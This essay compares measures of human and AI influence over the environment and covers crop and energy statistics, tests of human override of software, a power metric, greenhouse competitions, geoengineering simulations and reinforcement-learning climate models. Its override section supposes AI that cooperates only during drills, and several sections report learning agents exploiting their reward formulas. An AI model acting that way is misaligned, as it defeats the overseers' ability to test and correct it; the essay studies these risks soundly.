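Growing food for people already takes a large share of what plants produce on land, and ecologists use that share to measure how strongly humans affect other species. Other researchers compare humans with animals and machines by weight, movement or energy use. Humans come first on some of these scales and well behind on others. All of these methods measure footprint, though, and measuring control requires different tests.

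### Plant growth and damaged ecosystems

Net primary production is the plant matter that photosynthesis adds each year, minus what the plants use in respiration. It feeds nearly all the animals, fungi and microbes on land. Human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP) is the share of it that people harvest or prevent through land use.

On a piece of land, natural forest would add ten tonnes of carbon a year. A farmer clears the land and grows wheat, which adds seven tonnes, and harvests five of them. The farmer has appropriated eight of the original ten tonnes, three by preventing growth and five by harvesting, which leaves two for everything else living there.

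Krausmann, Erb and colleagues made this calculation for the whole world in *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century* (2013). They used statistics and maps to estimate harvests, grazing, logging and the fires people cause, and a computer model to estimate how much would have grown if people had left the land alone. HANPP rose from 13% of this potential growth in 1910 to 25% in 2005. Over the same period the population almost quadrupled and economic output grew more than seventeenfold. HANPP grew more slowly than either, mainly because crop yields rose. The area of cropland nearly doubled, yet the growth lost because land had been turned into cropland was slightly smaller in 2005 than in 1910.

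Higher yields often come with fossil fuel use, soil degradation and loss of species, which HANPP doesn't measure. In parts of the Nile delta and the Netherlands, farmers use so much water and fertiliser that their land produces more than wild vegetation would. This lowers HANPP even if almost no wild species are left. The measure also covers only land, so fishing doesn't count.

Recent HANPP figures differ widely. Arcadia Foundation's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025), a summary of an annual scientific assessment, gives 30%, three times the level the assessment treats as safe. Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026), which accompanies the next year's assessment, gives 21%. Harvests did not fall by nearly a third in a year, so most of the difference probably comes from a change in data or method. Trends in HANPP are therefore meaningful only within a single series.

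HANPP can also miss land that changes without anyone farming or logging it, such as a northern forest that dries out as the climate warms. *Breaching planetary boundaries* (Stenzel, Ben Uri and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines HANPP with a second indicator, EcoRisk, which tracks how far an area's vegetation and its balances of water, carbon and nitrogen have shifted. The paper uses a global vegetation model to calculate both indicators for every year since 1600.

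In *Mapping functional biosphere integrity via human appropriated NPP and ecosystem change*, Stenzel, Priesner and colleagues (2026) compared their results with ten other indicators of ecosystem health to decide how much change is too much. The *Biointegrity data viewer* from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) lists the limits. An area leaves the safe zone when people appropriate more than 5% of its plant growth or EcoRisk exceeds 0.35. It is at high risk above 23% or 0.55.

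By these limits, 60% of the world's land is outside the safe zone and 38% is at high risk. PIK's *60 percent of the world’s land area is in a precarious state* (2025) reports figures of 37% and 14% for 1900, so people had damaged much land before most of the warming happened. The maps end in 2014, so the "current" figures are more than a decade old. The 5% limit is also strict, since an area can fail it while 95% of its potential growth remains. The totals are based on area, so they give a hectare of tundra the same weight as a hectare of rainforest.

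### The weight of built things

Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* that the mass of things people have made and still use had overtaken the dry mass of all living organisms by about 2020. Water makes up about half the weight of living things overall, and human-made mass has been doubling roughly every 20 years, so counting the water would move the date to about 2040.

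Galbraith and colleagues calculate that this stock grows by about 110 million tonnes a day, nearly 20 times the weight of the Great Pyramid. It has risen from 18 to 140 tonnes per person in about a century. Machines also move around 320 billion tonnes of rock and soil a year, apparently about ten times as much as all natural processes at the Earth's surface.

Weight is a poor guide to environmental effects. Galbraith and colleagues point out that extracting and processing a kilogram of gold can do far more harm than digging up a kilogram of gravel. All the world's aircraft weigh only about two million tonnes but burn fuel extremely fast. The weight estimates could also be wrong by a factor of more than three for most categories of objects.

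Equipment for storing, processing and displaying information weighs about a billion tonnes, or 0.1% of the total. Eight billion people weigh about 430 million tonnes, according to *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025), so this equipment may already outweigh humanity. But the category is much broader than AI hardware, and its weight does not show that televisions and hard drives have more influence than people.

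Trucks and cement works help people build more trucks and cement works, whereas most animal constructions, such as termite mounds, do little to help the animals build more of them. Galbraith and colleagues think this feedback partly explains the technosphere's rapid growth. They add that it doesn't make the technosphere autonomous, because people still have to build and maintain it.

### Who moves the most

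Rosenberg and colleagues measure movement by multiplying the total mass of a species by the distance its members travel in a year. People travel an average of about 30 kilometres a day, mostly in vehicles. Their bodies alone account for about 4,000 billion tonne-kilometres a year. Wild land mammals, birds, insects and other land arthropods together total about 100 billion, so people move about 40 times as much. The true figure for animals could be several times higher because researchers have tracked few species, but even the highest estimate is far below the human total.

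Marine animals change the ranking.

| Group | Movement (billion tonne-km a year) | Power used for movement (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Wild land mammals | 30 | 2 |
| Wild birds | 30 | 9 |
| People walking | 600 | 50 |
| Marine mammals | 1,000 | 20 |
| People, all transport | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Fish | 30,000 | 4,000 |

Whether fish or people's machines rank first in movement depends on whether vehicles count. Fish move more than seven times as much biomass as people do, although the estimate for marine animals could be wrong by a factor of five. Fish and people use about the same energy to move, because a person in a car also has to move the car. Counting the weight of passenger vehicles adds about 40,000 billion tonne-kilometres to the human total, roughly as much as the movement of all life on Earth. Sea freight adds more than 100,000 billion.

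The decline in the movement of marine animals is better evidence of human influence over the oceans than the distance people travel. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that this movement has fallen from about 80,000 to 30,000 billion tonne-kilometres a year since 1850, mainly because of fishing and whaling. The decrease is about 12 times all human movement today.

The measure still leaves out the ecological effects of movement, which can differ greatly between two species that move the same mass over the same distance. Large animals spread nutrients in their dung, while a commuter on a train carries almost nothing from one ecosystem to another.

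### Energy and data centres

Photosynthesis supplies nearly all the energy that living things use. Krausmann and colleagues' figures imply that natural vegetation on land would add about 59 billion tonnes of carbon a year. Plant matter stores roughly 37 megajoules of energy per kilogram of carbon, so this is a flow of about 70 terawatts. Photosynthesis in the ocean adds nearly as much. The technosphere uses about 20 terawatts, roughly a sixth of the combined total for land and ocean.

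The same conversion puts the 14.8 billion tonnes of plant carbon that people appropriated in 2005 at about 17 terawatts. That is almost the rate at which the technosphere uses energy, most of which comes from fossil fuels. A measure that counted only fuel and electricity would therefore miss nearly half of the energy that people take.

The best available global figure for AI's energy use covers data centres, which run AI and most other online services. The International Energy Agency estimates that they used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That is an average of 55 gigawatts, or about 0.3% of the technosphere's 20 terawatts.

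That percentage compares data centres' electricity use with 20 terawatts of primary energy, which includes the heat that power stations lose when they burn fuel. If gas plants with an efficiency of 40% supplied all the electricity, they would burn about 140 gigawatts of gas, or 0.7% of the technosphere's energy. Wind and solar power involve no such heat loss, so the true share depends on the mix of supplies and on how statisticians count renewable energy.

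Most of this electricity probably does not run AI. The IEA doesn't give AI's share here, but it reports that total data-centre use grew by 17% in 2025, or about 70 terawatt-hours, while use by AI-focused centres grew by 50%. If AI-focused centres accounted for the whole increase, their use rose from about 140 to 210 terawatt-hours, or 44% of the total. Their share would be lower if use by other centres also grew, and higher if it fell. The figure is also imprecise for AI itself, since ordinary data centres run some AI and AI-focused ones may do other work.

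Data centres use 55 gigawatts of power, more than all wild land mammals, birds and marine mammals use to move and about the same as people use for walking. Based on the IEA's figures, data centres cause roughly 175 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, a little under 0.5% of the world's fossil emissions. Artificial systems as a whole already account for enormous energy use and emissions, but AI's share is very small.

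AI's energy use does not measure how many decisions it makes, either. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently been falling at least tenfold a year, while newer uses such as video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times as much as a short text answer. A company could double its electricity bill by making videos without giving AI any more decisions, and it could let software set a dam's entire schedule without any visible change in the bill.

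### Which people, and which companies

Global totals don't show the large differences between people. Rosenberg and colleagues find that high-income countries have 16% of the world's population but account for about 30% of human movement, while low-income countries have 9% of the population and account for 4%. In 2005, HANPP per person was 5.8 tonnes of carbon in Latin America and 1.3 in Asia, partly because Latin America exports food and Asia imports it. If HANPP is counted where food is eaten, some of Latin America's HANPP belongs to people on other continents.

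A few companies may affect the environment more than entire countries do. Österblom, Jouffray and colleagues (2015), in *Transnational Corporations as ‘Keystone Actors’ in Marine Ecosystems*, estimated that 13 companies controlled 11–16% of the world's marine catch and 19–40% of its largest and most valuable fish stocks. They compared these companies to keystone species, such as some predators, which affect an ecosystem out of proportion to their numbers. The companies operate through subsidiaries in many countries and take part in the negotiations that set fishing rules.

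Fossil fuel production is similarly concentrated. In its 2024 *Carbon Majors* report, the think tank InfluenceMap traced 80% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement between 2016 and 2022 to 57 companies and state producers. Most of those emissions occur when customers burn the fuel, so the emissions from a litre of petrol could be attributed to the oil company, the driver or the government that built the road. Each choice is defensible, but adding them together would count the same emissions three times.

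This concentration affects how quickly AI could take over decisions. If 13 seafood companies let software decide where their ships fish and what the companies buy, the software would influence a substantial part of the world's catch. The ships, fuel use and total catch might barely change in the first year, in which case none of the footprint measures would detect the shift in control.

### Why a large footprint does not show control

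Fish have a huge footprint when measured by movement, but no fish plans or regulates the total. The movement of farm animals totals about 1,000 billion tonne-kilometres a year, around ten times that of all wild land animals, yet farmers decide where their animals graze, whether they breed and when they die. A growing population of machines could likewise have a larger footprint every year without controlling it.

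People's own footprint can also change without anyone controlling it. After communism collapsed in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, farming there declined sharply and HANPP dropped from 22% to 16%, though no government had set out to leave more plants for wildlife. So a falling footprint would not by itself show that people had gained control of the environment.

Planetary boundaries, the limits a group of Earth scientists has proposed for keeping the planet stable, help distinguish humanity's impact on the planet from its control over it. PIK and Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026) counts seven of the nine boundaries as breached. Globaïa's *A Living Field Guide* (2026) puts carbon dioxide at 426 parts per million, against a boundary of 350. People caused these breaches, but hardly anyone wanted them. The ozone layer, which governments deliberately protected, is still within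 its boundary.

### Testing who makes a difference

Measuring an agent's influence requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the agent. This can be hard even in simple cases. Suppose a government allows fishing boats to take 100 tonnes of fish from a bay, and either of two fleets could catch the full amount. If one fleet disappears, the other still catches 100 tonnes. Removing one fleet at a time therefore gives each an influence of zero, although together they take the whole catch.

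The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953, which is to average what each participant adds over every order in which they could join. The fleet that arrives first adds 100 tonnes and the next one adds nothing, so each gets an average of 50. This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but it would mislead a government that wanted to know how many fish it could save by banning one fleet, because the answer is still zero.

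The same difficulty affects claims about dominant companies. A company that catches 5% of the world's fish has less than 5% of the influence over fish stocks if its competitors would catch whatever fish it left. It may have more if it can persuade a government to raise the quota.

A better test of control than removal is to change the goal and see whether the result follows. If someone turns a thermostat from 20°C to 18°C and the room cools, that person controls the temperature, at least on that day. If the room then returns to 18°C after someone opens a window, the control loop also corrects for disturbances.

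A river authority could test its software in the same way, by overriding it with a different water release on randomly chosen days and recording how often the river reaches the level the engineers asked for. Even a perfect record would leave some doubt. If overrides fail 5% of the time, there is about a 5% chance of seeing 60 successes in a row, so 60 successes cannot rule out a failure rate slightly below 5%. Testing for rare but disastrous failures would take far more trials.

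Small overrides on quiet days are also easier than large ones during a flood, when farmers, power traders and the town all depend on the software's plan. The authority would need occasional full drills in which engineers ran the dam by hand for several days. A system that could recognise a drill might cooperate only during drills, so this test is most convincing for simple software. Nobody can run such trials for the whole planet, so the evidence has to come from past attempts to change course.

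### Counting decisions

One way to calculate the share of decisions that software makes, weighted by their consequences, is

share = (sum of w × m) / (sum of w),

where w is the difference that a choice could make, such as the volume of water at stake, and m is 1 if software chose without a person and 0 otherwise.

Suppose software makes 990 small adjustments to a reservoir in a month, each affecting 1,000 cubic metres of water, while engineers make ten large releases of a million cubic metres each. Software has then made 99% of the decisions but controlled only 9% of the water. If the water authority automates the ten large releases too, the software's share of decisions rises by one percentage point and its share of the water rises by 91.

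Volume is only one possible weight, and an angler who wanted the April surge back would choose a different one. So any published figure should come with its weights, and preferably with the results under several other sets of weights.

Decisions that a person approves without checking are also hard to classify. An authority could measure how often this happens by mixing bad recommendations in with the real ones and counting how many the engineers reject, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons to test baggage screeners. If engineers catch 30 out of 100, treating all their approvals as human decisions would overstate human control. But the authority would have to stop any bad recommendations the engineers missed before a gate opened.

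Nobody seems to have published a weighted share of this kind for the world's land, water and wildlife. Records exist for some dams, grids and farms, but companies rarely release them. For now, the measure is therefore more useful for tracking one organisation over several years than for judging whether machines have overtaken humanity.

### A formal measure of human power

Some researchers have tried to measure a person's power directly by how many different goals they could achieve. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) develops such a measure for AI systems to increase. The AI needs to know what people might want and how they would behave if they wanted it, but not what they actually want.

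For each possible goal, the measure assigns a number C between 0 and 1. C is 1 if the goal is already met. Otherwise it is the person's chance of achieving the goal, with a discount for delay. With the setting that Heitzig and Potham suggest, the person's power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the squares of C:

I = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + … ).

For example, a reservoir manager might have four water levels to choose from, including the current one. If the manager can reliably get all four, and the delay is short enough to ignore, the sum is 4 and the manager has 2 bits of power. If software blocks half of all attempts to change the level, C falls to 0.5 for the three goals that require a change. The sum becomes 1 + 3 × 0.25, or 1.75, which gives about 0.8 bits. If the software blocks every attempt, the manager has zero bits, even if the current level is the one the manager wants.

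This fits Chin and colleagues' definition of control fairly well, because it gives no credit for a satisfactory outcome that the person could not change. Squaring C also gives more weight to reliable control, so being able to choose between two certain outcomes counts for more than between two gambles.

An older measure, "empowerment", which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, uses information theory to calculate how much information a person's actions could transmit to the future state of the world. It doesn't depend on whether the person understands which action leads to which result, so someone facing 100 unlabelled levers could have a high score. Heitzig and Potham's newer measure uses a model of how people actually behave, including their limited knowledge. Engineers who still had a manual control panel but had forgotten how to predict floods would lose power by the newer measure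 and might keep it by the older one.

Heitzig and Potham also combine the power of many people in a way that gives most weight to those with the least. In a simple version, total power is

P = −log₂(2^(−I₁) + 2^(−I₂) + … ).

If a power company's manager and an angler have 2 bits each, P is 1. If a new system gives the manager 4 bits and leaves the angler with none, the average is unchanged but P falls to about −0.1. Giving the manager even more power could never raise P above zero while the angler has none. Penalizing inequality this way is a moral choice, and someone who cared only about whether any humans remained in charge would want a different formula.

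The results depend heavily on the list of goals. Dividing each of the four water levels into ten finer ones would raise the manager's power from 2 bits to 5.3 without changing anything at the dam. Calculating P for humanity would also require a model of the world and of how everyone in it behaves. Heitzig and Potham provide theory and simple examples and leave large-scale estimates to a companion paper. For now, their formula works best for comparing two ways of running the same system with the same list of goals.

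### Measures to read together

No single number can answer all three versions of the question about overtaking, but four measures would cover most of it:

- HANPP and EcoRisk, for how much people and their machines are changing life on land, with a separate figure for the loss of marine animals.
- The energy that AI and the machines it directs use, as a share of the technosphere's total.
- The share of consequential environmental choices that software makes without effective human checking, with the weights stated.
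- The share of attempts to override the software that succeed, how long they take and who is able to make them.

If AI's energy use rose tenfold but people still made the important choices and their overrides always worked, people would still be in control, using larger tools. If software made 90% of the weighted choices while overrides still worked, machines would have overtaken people only on the measure of decisions. If overrides began to fail, people would be losing control even if AI used no more energy than today. The cause would not necessarily be a machine, because a broken gate or a rival company can also defeat an override.

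HANPP might stay the same in all of these cases, because software could harvest the same crops from the same fields. It would still be worth tracking because it shows what happens to other species, whoever is in charge.

The first two measures already have rough global values, but the other two exist at best as internal records in individual organisations. Dam operators, grid companies and the largest fishing firms could start publishing those two measures without waiting for a global standard, and regulators could ask for the override results whenever they renew a licence.

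## What steering the environment requires, and how AI systems have done at it

Looking after a river for thirty years would take abilities that a dam's gate controller doesn't need, so override records can show who controls the dam this year but not whether an AI system could manage the river for that long. A person or machine steering an environment has to measure the right things, predict the effects of its actions and have enough means of acting. It also has to keep to its plan and goal for decades, long enough for slow changes to happen, yet be able to revise the goal when circumstances change.

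No set of sensors covers everything, so anyone steering the environment has to choose what to measure based on their goal. Oceanographers track ocean heat with nearly 4,000 robotic Argo floats, most of which dive to 2,000 metres and report every ten days. Nobody has a comparable network for soil fungi or most insects. Fisheries scientists estimate many fish stocks from catches and survey trawls, so they may not notice a decline until a year after it starts.

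Chin and colleagues take the next requirement from Ashby and his fellow cyberneticist Roger Conant, who argued in 1970 that every good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates. The model has to cover an action's later effects as well as its immediate ones, which is hard when the effects are slow. A forester may plant oaks that take a century to mature, and some of the carbon dioxide people emit today will stay in the air for thousands of years.

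Chin and colleagues rank goals in four levels, with people's ideals at the top, followed by strategic, tactical and operational goals. For a river, the ideal might be a healthy valley, the strategic goal a recovering salmon population, the tactical goal a surge of water each spring, and the operational goal opening a particular gate on Tuesday. An operator can check the gate within minutes. The salmon may take twenty years to recover, and if they don't return, somebody has to decide whether to change the surge or give up on salmon. AI systems have mostly shown skill at the operational level.

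### What went wrong in Biosphere 2

People found even a small environment hard to regulate. In September 1991 eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a 1.27-hectare glass and steel complex in Arizona, and stayed for two years. It contained a farm, a small rainforest, a marsh, a desert and an ocean with a coral reef. Power came from outside, but the air, water and food were supposed to be recycled inside.

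Over sixteen months, oxygen in Biosphere 2 fell from 21% of the air to about 14%. Microbes in the rich farm soil were using up oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide faster than the plants could reverse the exchange. The crew became short of breath, as if they were living at around 4,000 metres, and in January 1993 the managers had oxygen pumped in. Carbon dioxide should have risen as the oxygen fell, and the missing carbon puzzled the staff. *Oxygen Loss in Biosphere 2* (Severinghaus et al., 1994) traced it to the building's concrete, which had absorbed the gas.

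In *Biosphere 2 and Biodiversity* (1996), Joel Cohen and David Tilman reported that 19 of the 25 vertebrate species in Biosphere 2 had died out, along with all the pollinating insects, while ants and cockroaches multiplied.

The instruments for measuring oxygen worked, but the crew's model left out the concrete, and they had no quick way to make more oxygen once they knew it was falling. Earth's atmosphere holds so much oxygen that a similar imbalance would take a very long time to matter, but nobody outside could pump more in. Engineers sealed the concrete before a second crew entered in 1994, which was possible only because the first crew could leave.

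### Having enough responses

Ashby's law of requisite variety, explained in the discussion of Haff's argument, quantifies how a controller's means of action limit its control. A controller with R responses to D disturbances cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below D/R.

Suppose the weather can raise a greenhouse's temperature, lower it or leave it unchanged, and can do the same to the humidity. That makes nine possible disturbances (3 × 3). A grower who can only heat, cool or do nothing has three responses, so at least three outcomes (9/3) remain. The grower can always get the temperature right, but the air will sometimes be too damp and sometimes too dry. Adding a machine that can moisten the air, dry it or stay off gives the grower nine combinations of settings, which makes it possible to get both temperature and humidity right every time.

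It becomes possible only if the settings are independent. Opening a roof vent cools a greenhouse but usually also dries it, so the grower has fewer useful combinations than the number of settings suggests. Environmental policies often have this problem. Planting a fast-growing forest stores carbon but may also dry up a stream, so a government that wants to store carbon and keep the stream needs another response.

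Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do (its intrinsic variety) from what it will do in practice (its effective variety). A fisheries ministry may have the legal power to close any fishing ground but never use it before an election. Software could raise effective variety by using every setting the equipment has, at any hour, but it can't add new ones. But a subordinate system with more responses also has more ways to act against its owner's goals.

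### What chaos prevents, and what it allows

In a chaotic system, small errors grow until they make the forecast useless. Suppose an instrument measures some quantity to within a millionth of its full range, and the error doubles every day. After 20 days the error has grown by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, and is about as large as the full range. An instrument a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only ten days.

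Fuqing Zhang and colleagues put the practical limit for forecasting daily weather at around ten days in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019). Reducing errors in the starting data to a tenth of their current size would extend that limit by up to five days.

The limit may be less firm than that. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of an AI forecasting model, GraphCast, until its forecasts matched the weather that had occurred. These forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days. But they used the later weather to find the adjustments, which forecasters can't do in advance. Some of the improvement came from correcting GraphCast's biases, since the same starting conditions helped a second AI model much less.

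A controller that can keep correcting, as people do when they seed clouds, needs much less foresight. In the example above, the error after one day is only two millionths. A controller that measures the system every day and gives it a small push in the right direction can hold it near a target indefinitely, even though it could never predict where the system would have gone without the pushes. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed mathematically in *Controlling Chaos* (1990) how small, well-timed changes can keep a chaotic system on a regular path.

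Chaos can reduce the effort needed to steer a system, because a small push grows as fast as a small error. In the 1980s NASA engineers sent an old satellite to a comet with very little fuel by flying it repeatedly past the Moon, where tiny changes of course have large effects. Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun (2022) tried the idea on a three-variable model of moving air that normally flips between two states at irregular intervals. They kept it in one state with small nudges chosen using short forecasts. The real atmosphere has far more variables, and nobody can nudge it that precisely.

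Chaos therefore gives humans little protection from a planner that keeps correcting, even if it rules out the rigid master plan that Barak and Edelman had in mind. Whoever measures more accurately and acts sooner has the advantage. If errors double every hour and a controller can correct only errors up to eight times its measurement error, it has three hours to act, which is enough for software but not for a committee that meets weekly. For slow systems, such as the planet's average temperature, a yearly decision may be frequent enough, and an AI system would gain little from being faster. Chaos thus protects people least in power grids, floods and computer networks, where they have the least time to react.

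### Growing tomatoes by software

Greenhouses allow a fair test of feedback control because the operator can measure most of what matters and change it within minutes. Wageningen University & Research, in the Netherlands, has run four rounds of the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, in which teams write software to grow a crop at a profit. In the first round, in 2018, the winning software grew 6% more saleable cucumbers than experienced growers and made 17% more net profit.

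*Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2020) describes the second and longer round. Five teams from several countries each ran a 96-square-metre compartment remotely, and Dutch growers ran a sixth themselves. The trial lasted from 20 December 2019 to 29 May 2020. The teams' software chose settings for lamps, heating, screens, vents, carbon dioxide and watering, and exchanged data with the greenhouse every five minutes. Methods ranged from simple rules to reinforcement learning, often combined with advice from horticulturists.

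All five teams made a higher net profit than the growers, who made €3.10 per square metre compared with €6.86 for the winning team. The growers picked about as much fruit as the best teams but spent more on it. They used the most heat, and near the end they doubled the number of stems to eight per square metre to get two more clusters from each. This increased the harvest but raised labour costs enough to lower their profit.

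The result is good evidence that software can manage a greenhouse climate at least as well as skilled people. It is weaker evidence about how much better, because growers ran only one compartment, and a different group might have avoided the expensive extra stems. The accounts included the costs of energy, plants and crop work but not the cost of writing the software. Staff planted, pruned, picked and measured the crop by hand, following weekly instructions from the teams. A calibrated simulation of the greenhouse by Hemming and colleagues suggested that even the winning team could have earned another €1.40 per square metre with a different lighting schedule.

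Later rounds gave the software more independence. In the third, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Familiar face leads team Koala to win the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*, five teams grew lettuce with fully autonomous algorithms. The fourth, in autumn 2024, used dwarf tomatoes, a crop with little past data. Maree, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato*, report that from 15 September until harvest the teams had no access to their own software. They could only watch a public dashboard and ask the organisers for permission to intervene. This round had no human growers for comparison, and the sixth compartment, labelled the reference, ran on the organisers' own algorithm.

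All six algorithms ran for more than two months without crashing and made a profit, from €0.04 to €0.34 per square metre per day. The algorithm from Zhejiang University in China won mainly by leaving the pots close together, averaging about 40 per square metre, compared with 23 to 33 for the others. Growers normally move such plants apart so that the leaves don't overlap.

One algorithm used a weighing scale to determine when the plants needed water. Changes in the number of pots on the scale caused it to stop watering until people stepped in. Every algorithm also harvested 5 to 11 days too late. Maree and colleagues calculate that better timing would have raised the winner's profit by 17% and the runner-up's by half. The overhead cameras had a poor view of the lower fruit, so the software could not measure how ripe it was. The scoring also penalised an early harvest more than a late one,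 which made some delay sensible.

The winning plants grew thin stems, tangled with their neighbours and were hard to move. These problems did not affect the score, but they would matter to a commercial grower. An algorithm that maximises a stated profit is not rewarded for avoiding damage that the formula leaves out.

People still checked the leaves for pests, made the final decisions about biological pest control, spaced the pots and repaired the equipment. In Wageningen University & Research's *Winner of the 4th Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge announced* (2025), project leader Silke Hemming said that no commercial grower had yet automated a full growing cycle.

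A greenhouse also leaves out most of what makes an environment hard to steer. Glass keeps out competing plants and animals, except some insects, and the operator chooses a single species to grow. Bumblebees pollinated the dwarf tomatoes, but people supplied the hives and told the algorithms when to keep the blackout screens open so that the bees could find their way home. Staff cleared the tables after 80 days at most, so a mistake could not carry over into the next crop, whereas a river authority that harms a salmon run has to work with the fish that are left.

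### Holding the world's temperature in a model

Climate scientists have tested feedback on a planetary scale, though only in computer simulations. Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth by putting sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms tiny droplets, or aerosols, that reflect sunlight. Some researchers study whether aircraft could cool the Earth by releasing sulphur dioxide there.

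Ben Kravitz and colleagues (2017), in *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering to Meet Multiple Simultaneous Climate Objectives*, ran a detailed climate model from 2020 to 2099 with very high greenhouse gas emissions. An algorithm tried to hold three temperature measures at their 2020 levels: the global average, the difference between the hemispheres, and the difference between the equator and the poles. It could inject sulphur dioxide at 15° and 30° north and south, which gave it enough independent ways to influence all three measures.

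Once a year, the algorithm compared the simulated temperatures with the targets and set the next year's injections. For a single target, the rule is roughly

injection = estimated need + a × (current error) + b × (sum of past errors),

where a and b are fixed numbers. The last term makes up for a bad estimate. If a tonne of sulphur dioxide cools the planet half as much as the designers expected, the first injections will be too small and the planet will be slightly too warm. The error adds up from year to year, and the injections grow until it disappears.

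The algorithm met all three targets. A larger project by Simone Tilmes and colleagues (2018) repeated the simulation 20 times with slightly different starting conditions. Because weather is chaotic, it soon differed from one run to the next, but the algorithm kept temperatures near their targets every time. This shows that a controller can manage a simulated climate without being able to predict its weather.

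The designers had tuned the algorithm on the same model they tested it on, which a critic could object to. Kravitz and colleagues had already partly answered this objection in 2014, in *Explicit Feedback and the Management of Uncertainty in Meeting Climate Objectives with Solar Geoengineering*. They designed a strategy for dimming sunlight in one climate model and applied it in another, which stood in for the real world. Yearly corrections kept the second model much closer to the target than a schedule fixed in advance did, especially when the designers had misjudged how strongly the climate would respond.

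Even so, the simulated planet was much easier to manage than the real one. The algorithm had perfect measurements and one set of targets that nobody disputed. In the last year it injected 51 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, about three times what Mount Pinatubo released in 1991 and more than any existing fleet of aircraft could deliver. It controlled only yearly average temperatures. Summers were cooler and winters warmer than in 2020, rainfall declined, and the carbon dioxide would have gone on acidifying the ocean. If the injections had stopped, most of the warming they had masked would have appeared within a decade or two, so whoever started them would have had to keep the same goal for generations.

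The algorithm is also far simpler than anything people now call AI. A few lines of arithmetic were enough to hold the temperature in the simulations, and a more intelligent controller would have done only slightly better. If the simulations are roughly right, the obstacle to controlling the world's temperature is getting the aircraft, the money and the power to keep flying when other countries object, rather than a lack of intelligence.

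### Learning to manage a world of three variables

The aerosol model contains no economy and no politics. A separate line of research includes society, at the cost of simplifying nearly everything else. Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019), in *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, trained AI systems on two such models. The smaller describes the whole world with three quantities: A, the excess carbon in the air; Y, yearly economic output; and S, accumulated knowledge about renewable energy. They change as follows:

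- change in A = emissions − A/τ_A
- change in Y = βY − θAY
- change in S = renewable energy produced − S/τ_S

Here τ_A sets how slowly carbon leaves the air, and τ_S sets how slowly knowledge fades. Without damage from carbon, the economy would grow at β = 3% a year. The damage lowers this rate by θA, and growth stops when A reaches 350 billion tonnes. As knowledge accumulates, renewable energy replaces fossil fuel and emissions fall.

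The simulation starts with 240 billion tonnes of excess carbon and output of $70 trillion. Output grows at a base rate, β, of 3% a year, minus climate damage of 3% × 240/350, or about 2.1%, which leaves growth of about 0.9%. The AI system can make renewables cheaper relative to fossil fuels, halve β, do both or do nothing. It fails if carbon exceeds 345 billion tonnes or output falls below $40 trillion. If it does nothing, the simulation drifts towards a stagnant economy that runs on fossil fuels. But halving β at the start turns the 0.9% growth into a decline of about 0.6% a year, so a planner can't use that policy for long.

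Strnad and colleagues' system was not given the equations. It tried policies, received rewards for staying away from the limits and started again after each failure, for up to 10,000 attempts. It learned to use both policies first, then let the economy grow again while still supporting renewables. An older mathematical method, which divides the possible states into a grid, had ruled out such routes from the starting point. Training took an hour or two on an ordinary laptop.

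The larger model has seven variables, including population and temperature, and runs for up to 500 years. The system at first learned to do nothing between years 20 and 60, which seemed harmless but led to crossing the carbon limit after year 100. It learned to act early only after many more attempts, then got worse again with further training. Strnad and colleagues suspect that examples from the calm later decades had filled its memory and displaced the crucial early ones.

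The system also eventually learned to succeed when it received only the figures for population, capital and renewable knowledge, and none for carbon or temperature. Random measurement errors, which are common in real environmental data, were more damaging than missing information and could sharply reduce its success in the more complex model.

The results depended on the reward, and a goal that sounded sensible could still allow an outcome that hardly anybody would choose. When Strnad and colleagues rewarded the system only for staying within the limits, it sometimes settled in a poor, fossil-fuelled state just inside them. From there it could never reach the better future and had to keep intervening forever.

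Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?*, tested four learning algorithms with three kinds of reward on the three-variable model. Different combinations found different routes, but the successful ones generally took strong action in the early decades. None of the algorithms seemed able to succeed from some starting points, because the economy was already too large for the available knowledge of renewable energy and used fossil fuel to meet the rest of its demand.

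In these experiments, one decision-maker governs the whole Earth. Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations*, instead divided the simulated world among up to eight AI agents, each with its own economy but sharing the same atmosphere. When all the agents had the same environmental goal, groups of six or eight reached the sustainable future in over 90% of tests, about as often as a single agent, but they needed much more training.

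Success became much less common when one agent cared only about its own economic output, and an agent that wanted as much carbon as possible could prevent the others from succeeding. Success also fell when two agents shared the environmental goal but one of them suffered less climate damage. The protected agent did well for itself and had little reason to learn what effect its emissions had. Rudd-Jones and colleagues had to change the scoring after finding that, in some contests without a discount on future rewards, an agent could score more by slowing a destructive rival indefinitely than by reaching the sustainable future.

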